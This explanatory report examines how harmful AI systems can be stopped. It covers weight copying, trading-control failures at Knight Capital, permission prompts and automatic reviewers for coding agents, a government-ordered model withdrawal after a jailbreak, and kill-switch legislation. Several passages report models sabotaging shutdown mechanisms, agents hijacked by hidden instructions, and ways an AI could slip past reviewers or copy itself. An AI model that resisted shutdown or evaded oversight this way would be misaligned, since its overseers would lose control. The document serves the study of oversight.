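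A cloud provider can turn off a machine without understanding the program on it, but it first has to know which machine to turn off. Thousands of customers may be running similar software, and stopping all their machines could shut down a hospital's booking system along with the dangerous agent. Even after the provider finds the right machine, someone with the authority still has to order the shutdown.

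Chips are the hardest part of the system to do without. Anyone who has the chips can cut their power, but a manufacturer usually cannot turn off a chip it has already sold. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed built-in kill switches in 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Built-in switches would also not cover chips already in use.

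### Copies and open-weight models

An agent that uses a developer's service does not normally have a copy of the model. It can send its instructions and notes to another computer, but whatever runs there still needs the developer's service to run the model, so the developer can cut it off. The developer loses this control if somebody obtains the model's weights, the long lists of numbers that training produces, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the service.

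Copying a system's weights may not take long. If they fill one terabyte, a connection carrying ten gigabits a second can transfer them in about 13 minutes. A developer that noticed an hour later could turn off its own service, but the copy would keep running.

With an open-weight model, the developer deliberately gives up the ability to shut it down. Shutting it down would require finding every downloaded copy and getting its owner, or the company hosting it, to turn it off. Suppose there are 100 copies and investigators have an independent 99% chance of finding and stopping each one. The chance that they stop all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

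Investigators have fewer places to search for a large model than for a small one. A small model can run on a home computer, where nobody else may notice it. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips, so most copies will probably run in data centres, where providers know who is paying. A determined search is therefore more likely to find copies of the most capable models, at least until someone produces a smaller version that is nearly as good.

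A developer could train an open-weight model to stop whenever it received a signed message from a trusted authority. This would help with copies that had escaped by accident, if the message reached them and they obeyed it. But anyone who holds the weights can block the message or retrain the model to ignore it, and someone who wanted to use the model for an attack would have good reason to do so first.

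## Prior approval in automated trading and coding agents

Prior approval happens before a system acts, whereas switching off a harmful system is a response to something it has already done. How much approval slows the work depends mostly on who or what gives it. Stock markets use automatic rules that check an order in a fraction of a second. The makers of coding agents, which write and run software for their users, at first had a person approve actions.

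### The market access rule

By 2010 a program could send more than 1,000 orders a second to an American stock exchange. Some brokers let customers send orders through the broker's connection without checks, a practice known as "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, worried about the damage a faulty program could do with such access. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a program that repeats an order for 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total.

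The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the exchange and block any that would take the broker or a customer over a preset limit or that look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must run these controls itself and cannot rely on a customer's assurance. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule took full effect in November 2011, eight months before its best-known violation, by Knight Capital.

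### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

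In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. A technician mistakenly copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once turned Power Peg on. When the programme opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer had a working counter.

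Over 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced that limit. If the positions grew steadily to their total of $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight did have software elsewhere in the firm that automatically stopped some trading strategies when their losses grew too large.

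In the 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees noticed the growing positions when trading began, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

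Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

### What liability and the market did to Knight

The losses left Knight short of capital and, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* (2013), almost bankrupted it. In July 2013 its parent company merged with Getco, another trading firm. Three months later, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under the market access rule.

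The penalty came more than fourteen months after the failure and was less than 3% of the $460 million trading loss. Knight already had a strong reason to be careful, since a second technician's time would have cost almost nothing compared with that loss. The threat of loss did not help because nobody at Knight knew that the eighth server was different. Once the market opened, a fine or loss of business could not have changed what the router did next.

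Liability could have helped earlier by making Knight look harder for such faults. In October 2011, another Knight system mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly whether it could prevent mistaken orders.

The market access rule did not lead Knight to look for weaknesses in its controls. When Knight first assessed them under the rule, it mostly listed the controls it had and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A legal duty to check actions in advance depends on someone examining the checks before they are needed. The SEC brought its case only after Knight's controls had failed.

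### Which decisions to give to people

The European Union's rules for automated trading combine several controls, including a requirement in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) that a firm be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at every exchange immediately. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, calls this ability essential. It resembles the "stop" button that EU law now requires for high-risk AI systems. But cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and Knight was completing almost 1,500 trades a second.

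The regulation therefore also requires automatic limits on the price, size and number of orders, applied before the orders leave the firm. If a trading strategy repeats too many times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds. At Knight's average rate, its positions would have grown by about $12 million in that time, so even a prompt alert works better alongside a limit that acts immediately.

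The European Commission requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise each new trading program or substantial update, and to review any important change to the live system. People make fewer but larger decisions under these rules. At Knight, they could have led to one careful review in late July. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server.

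Human approval at other points would not have helped. A person reviewing the 212 customer orders would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in how the router handled them. Reviewing the 4 million trades at 20 seconds each would have taken about 30,000 people working for the whole 45 minutes.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Early coding agents asked people to approve many small steps. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

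A high acceptance rate for commands might only mean that most of them are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, however, possibly because plans are easier to judge. A plan explains what the agent intends to do, while the effect of a single command may depend on files the user has never opened. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking a design.

As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic studied this across millions of interactions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, this share rose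 above 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%.

Experienced users thus seem to rely less on prior approval and more on stopping the agent when it goes wrong. This is sensible if a mistake wastes ten minutes of work, but not if the agent can delete the only copy of a company's customer records.

### How often people notice a dangerous command

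Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study to find out how carefully people read permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that Anthropic trained or instructed to sort safe actions from dangerous ones, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

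The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so an engineer protecting her own company's data would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because its agent can do more work when it interrupts users less. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, although people who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

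Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine without checking it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid did not flag. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

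### Replacing the person with another model

In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic review the default for most Claude Code subscribers. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without review. A fast filter screens riskier actions, and a slower check examines whatever the filter flags. If the review blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide what happens next.

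The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it that a dangerous command is safe. Unlike the assistant in the off-switch game, the agent does not need its own reason to defer, because the software will not run a command that the classifier has blocked.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it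 overwrite the project's history.

These cases are harder than the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In an outside test on deliberately ambiguous requests, the classifier missed most of the risky actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks for approval before doing something outside it. A separate agent now answers these requests in place of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). If the reviewing agent refuses, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

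OpenAI reports that sessions with the new reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. Claude Code's users approved a similar share, 97%, and may often have done so without reading the requests. An approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how good a reviewer is. Planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, is a much better test.

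Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, tried to hijack Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents with hidden instructions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the reviewer had little left to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a reviewer can help. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Sol had full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

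### How many reviewers approval needs

The number of people needed to review an agent's actions is

reviewers = actions per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

If agents take 1,000 actions an hour and each review lasts 20 seconds, a company needs about 5.6 reviewers working at any one time to check every action. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts would take about 17 people, without allowing for breaks. Twenty seconds is enough to read a command but often not enough to find out what it would delete. At two minutes per review, the company would need about 33 reviewers at any one time.

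Those reviewers would also become less attentive. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each prompt reaches the fiftieth in under 17 minutes. If reviewers then caught only 5% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the company would miss the rest even with more than five people on the payroll to review them.

A company could require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo. If 20 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible, one reviewer can spend three minutes on each. But the company first has to identify those 20. The table shows what would happen if an automatic filter did this with the same error rates that Anthropic measured for its classifier. Anthropic was looking for dangerous actions, which are not always irreversible, so the numbers are only an illustration.

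| | Actions sent to a person each hour | Irreversible actions missed each hour | Reviewers needed at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect filter** | 20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Fast filter alone** | 102 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| **Fast filter and slower check** | 21 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and these false alarms use up almost all of the savings. Adding the slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets more irreversible actions go ahead without human approval. A company with only one reviewer has to accept those misses or give its agents less dangerous work.

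### Harm from many small steps

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose an agent needs permission to send more than 100 customer records to another company at once. It could send 10,000 records in 100 batches without asking. Each batch looks minor, but the company that sent the records cannot get them back.

Knight's trades were small too, averaging about 100 shares. A limit on the size of each order would probably have allowed nearly all of them, but a limit on the total would have stopped the router quickly. The market access rule requires total limits, though brokers still make mistakes with them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that rely on separate controls without considering them together. Such a firm might not notice that one customer is sending too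 many messages through several connections.

Limits on totals work well for shares and dollars because they can be added up. Setting a limit is much harder for an agent that reads a password on Monday, opens a network connection on Tuesday and changes the backup schedule on Wednesday. Each step might be a normal part of its job, so a reviewer would have to see the whole sequence to recognise the problem. This is similar to the drifting assistant that Perez describes.

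An agent can also delegate part of a task to a second agent. The second agent's reviewer may mistake the first agent's instructions for the user's, so a task the user never requested appears authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it and checks the second agent's actions when that agent returns its results.

### Ways around the check

A reviewer can only stop actions that are sent to it for approval. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of people using Claude Code from a command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in Python or another common language to run, which was almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

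Frequent prompts probably encouraged this, since a user who has to approve a hundred harmless commands has good reason to stop the prompts. Fewer requests therefore make people more likely to keep the checks on, and also give them more time for each decision. Anthropic's automatic reviewer ignores the broadest of these rules, just as the market access rule prevents a broker's customers from opting out of its checks.

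Some gaps come from the design of the check. Claude Code does not review edits inside a project because users can usually reverse them. But an edited file may contain instructions that another program later carries out. Machine Heart reported that many risky changes got past the reviewer through such edits.

Unlike Knight's faulty router, a powerful AI system might look for gaps in the controls. It might work out where the limits are and keep each step below them, or use a tool that nobody checks. It might also propose something that no reviewer understands. Kolt warns that monitoring may fail when agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale they cannot match. More reviewers could check more decisions, but they would not understand them any better.

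Developers can sometimes arrange an agent's work so that reviewers have less to understand. An agent could reorganise a copy of a customer database without access to the original, making thousands of changes that are easy to discard. A person would then only need to approve replacing the original with the copy. This would protect the records from a mistake halfway through, but the reviewer would still need a reliable way to tell whether the new database was correct.

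## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the laws on shutting AI down

A reviewer can block one dangerous action and let an agent continue its other work, but if the model itself is dangerous, someone may have to withdraw it from all its users. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models in response to a letter from the American government, although no American law on AI specifies who can order such a withdrawal or on what evidence.

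### The letter and the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and according to Perez they were versions of the same system. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

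Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Perez cites an Axios report of a 90-minute deadline.

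CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day because it could not sort its users by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

The government cited its national security authorities and used an export control, which normally restricts sales of goods and technology abroad. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off users it does not cover. The government has not published the directive, and Perez notes that its exact legal basis remains unstated. An executive order on AI from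 a week earlier did not provide that basis, because it does not say who may halt a model.

### Anthropic's objections and the return of the models

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The letter gave no details, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

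The company also said that its own staff, outside testers and two governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, developers could hardly release any new models.

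Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government disclosed no finding that outsiders could compare with the company's account. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June. Fable, which had been on sale for three days before it was withdrawn, returned worldwide on 1 July after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the jailbreak that officials had seen.

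Perez approves of this gradual return because it depended on evidence, and says that existing laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about how a system should restart. In the same month, OpenAI objected but delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Perez's four questions divide the dispute into parts. The first, what can be stopped, caused little trouble. Anthropic controlled access to both models and could end it within hours, though not for foreigners alone.

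Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It complied with the government's letter but argued that the letter met none of these standards.

They also disagreed about what evidence was enough. Suppose withdrawing a model for three weeks costs its users and developer $1 billion, and a serious jailbreak would lead to attacks costing $20 billion. If the withdrawal prevented all the attacks, it would be worthwhile if the jailbreak had more than a 5% chance of being serious. But if attackers can use other models instead, the withdrawal might prevent only a tenth of the damage, or $2 billion, and the chance would have to exceed 50%. Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 therefore mattered as much as its claim that the jailbreak was minor.

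Perez regards the last question, whose knowledge counts, as the central one in the dispute. Anthropic knew the model best but stood to lose money. Officials may have had intelligence they could not share. Nobody independent of both had the job of deciding between them.

The order restrained a developer, and neither model had misbehaved on its own or resisted being shut down. The case is good evidence that a government can get a cooperative company to switch off a cooperative system in an evening, but it provides very little evidence about whether a government could shut down a system that resists or has copied itself elsewhere.

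### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

The Fable withdrawal was unusual because it came before any known harm. Perez's study shows what usually happens once harm has begun. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, set aside 80 to develop his method, and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers.

The models classified each incident by whether the AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. When the models disagreed, he applied rules he had set in advance, and he personally decided the disputed cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm.

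In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The table shows what stopped it in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A decision by a company or other private institution** | 76 | 32% |
| **An order from a regulator or other government body** | 58 | 24% |
| **A court order** | 41 | 17% |
| **A platform or cloud provider cutting it off** | 34 | 14% |
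| **An automatic cutoff inside the system** | 32 | 13% |

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after it began producing racist messages. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. Automatic cutoffs, the closest thing to the popular idea of a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop.

Perez counts a withdrawal as a stop only if it interrupts the harm, and this strict definition raises the 80% figure. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in California and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as having no stop.

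### Missing authority and missing technology

In all 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, a stop was possible in principle. In 340 of them, somebody had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632 the means were missing, and Perez distinguishes a lack of authority from a lack of technology. For years American courts used COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, despite well-documented complaints about its accuracy and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. Technology was lacking in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky. No technology then available would have stopped the car in time.

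| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic** | 128 | 11 |
| **Societal** | 129 | 14 |
| **Informational** | 236 | 50 |
| **Physical** | 13 | 51 |

Authority was missing in 506 cases, or 80%, but in only a fifth of those involving physical harm. The pattern also reversed for autonomous systems, which lacked the technology in 30 cases and the authority in five. Those 30 cases may not show that powerful AI systems mainly need better switches, because 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots, while only six involved software agents. A car at full speed is hard to stop safely because of its momentum, which a software agent doesn't have, and the agent's operator can often revoke its password.

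Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. The other was xAI's chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting an unrelated political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case resembles a capable system working out how to disable its off switch. The records end in May 2026, before that summer's attacks by AI agents.

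### How far to trust the classification

The two AI models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of the incidents. This sounds better than it is, because most incidents had no stop and two careless classifiers that usually answered "no stop" would also agree often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, which means the models achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Since they agreed 80% of the time, this implies that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, because (0.80 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63) is 0.46. They agreed 60% of the time on whether a stop would have been possible, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez points out that kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category.

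Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez chose 24 difficult or important incidents on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed the classification of five. He warns against applying that error rate to the whole collection, because easier cases should have fewer errors.

The division between missing authority and missing technology is the least reliable result. Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on it, and one of his rules counted deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as cases of missing authority. Someone who thinks platforms lack the technology to detect deepfakes reliably would classify many of these cases differently. If about 190 of the 506 cases were reclassified as missing technology, that would become the more common problem.

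The database also relies on reports of harm. An automatic cutoff that prevents an accident rarely makes the news, so the database probably understates how often such cutoffs work.

### What existing laws require

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system already running. The others mostly suspend a service or remove a customer's right to use it.

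Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act says that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. The developer must build in the means of stopping the system, and the organisation using it must provide the overseers. An organisation that has reason to think its system is dangerous must suspend it.

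The Act does not specify what evidence justifies pressing the button or what counts as a safe state. If somebody stops an agent halfway through moving patients' records from one hospital database to another, each database will have some of the records, and doctors may not know which one to check. Letting the agent finish might be safer, unless it is copying the records to a thief. The overseer might have only seconds to find out which it is doing.

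No public authority can press the stop button required by Article 14 either. National regulators can order a dangerous system off the market, and the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's power would be the closest European counterpart to the order against Fable. A provider that refuses to comply with the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

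South Korea lets the head of any central government agency order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient of the order must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because no single agency is responsible for preparing to use the power. Vietnam's law is the most detailed about who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and officials can also require them to.

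American law relies more on reporting. California and New York require developers to report cases where a model deceives them to escape their controls, if this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Neither state gives anyone the power to interrupt the model. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September does not mention halting a system.

The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 it ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The order relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied, since an outsider cannot easily confirm that no copy remains. Even an honest statement could be wrong if a misaligned system had copied itself without its developer's knowledge.

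Developers' own policies do not fill the gap. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for halting a model already in use. Anthropic did more than its framework promises when it withdrew Fable, though it was acting on a government order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that take more than $100 million of computing power to develop, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. It applies only if the company also operates the system, offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

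Covered companies would have to be able to block new requests, cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after an incident such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage would also count as an incident.

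Any order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might begin by limiting access to the model. The company itself would carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had acted. Officials could then use audits and inspections to check that it had.

A company that broke the law could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The larger fine would be severe for a company that only just met the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a developer that earned $50 billion a year from a model, or about $137 million a day, could lose less by paying the fine than by obeying, at least until a court intervened. A fine based on the model's revenue would avoid this.

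If the bill's text matches Anadolu's description, its definition of a covered company may leave two larger gaps. It could exclude a developer that only publishes an open-weight model, because that developer does not operate the copies other people run. It could also exclude a model that a developer keeps for its own research, because that model has no outside users, even though one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased.

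Another problem is that officials can respond to a system that hides its actions only if someone discovers them. The triggers are therefore most useful against systems that misbehave clumsily. Weil's punitive damages for near misses have the same weakness.

### The Senate and California

Public alarm about AI had grown by September. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. But Congress was moving slowly. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a shutdown bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as one of three AI bills without a timetable for a vote.

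Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. The Senate did not vote on the bill itself.

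Leaving the decision to shut down a model to companies reduces the danger of political misuse, but a company with a popular model has a reason to wait for better evidence. Even a company that is losing money may hesitate, as when Knight Capital's engineers tried to repair their faulty router while it went on trading.

The Frontier Act, a House bill from July, covers the development of AI as well as its use. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

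California had nearly adopted a shutdown requirement in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and every version of it under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that on 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require a kill switch. The order did not require companies to install one.

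Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They would require developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. Independent auditors would test the models. The state would also gain the power to limit the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

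The auditors could supply some of the independent judgement that was missing in June. But an auditor that depends on a developer for work may be reluctant to criticise it. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel therefore suggested that the state might assign auditors itself.

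The recommendations are not legally binding. California's legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December, and any bill they pass will probably go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. A state order to shut down a model could affect people well beyond California, because the company might have to shut it down for everyone, as Anthropic did.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Last reported step |
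|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | The secretary of Homeland Security | Sent to a House subcommittee |
| **AI Emergency Button Act** | The company | Paul blocked the shortcut on 16 September |
| **Frontier Act** | The commerce secretary, for development | Introduced in the House in July |
| **California's recommendations** | The state, if the company refuses to act | Published on 18 November |

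### The fear of misuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Reason that a government kill switch was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack. An administration could threaten to shut down a company that criticised it, or demand changes to a model as a condition of turning it back on.

Anthropic's history with the government makes this fear easy to understand. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March. This history does not show that the June order was retaliation,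 but outsiders have no good way to rule that out when the government withholds both its evidence and its legal reasoning.

Supporters of a kill switch law can answer that the government forced the withdrawal without one. Lieu wants the government to have a "clear authority and process," and his bill's list of incidents might restrain officials as well as empower them. Getting round Fable's safeguards to find minor flaws in code does not obviously match anything on that list. This answer is only partly convincing, because the bill, as reported, leaves export controls in place. An official who could not meet the new law's conditions could still send another letter like the one in June.

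Some of the conditions are also loose. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users could, taken literally, be "pursuing a goal its developer never intended". The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown in such a case, but only if somebody can challenge the order quickly. A company that disobeyed for a month while it argued in court would risk $600 million in penalties, at $20 million a day.

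Outsiders could misuse a shutdown control too. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A shutdown control therefore needs a way to check who is giving the order that is reliable and fast enough for an emergency.

### False security and disruption

Thierer also expects companies to do the minimum a law requires. He warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety," in which developers install the required switch and stop competing to be safer. The danger is greater if the switch depends on the model's cooperation. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models, several of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Some did so in up to 97% of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Putting that instruction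 in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, usually made resistance more likely.

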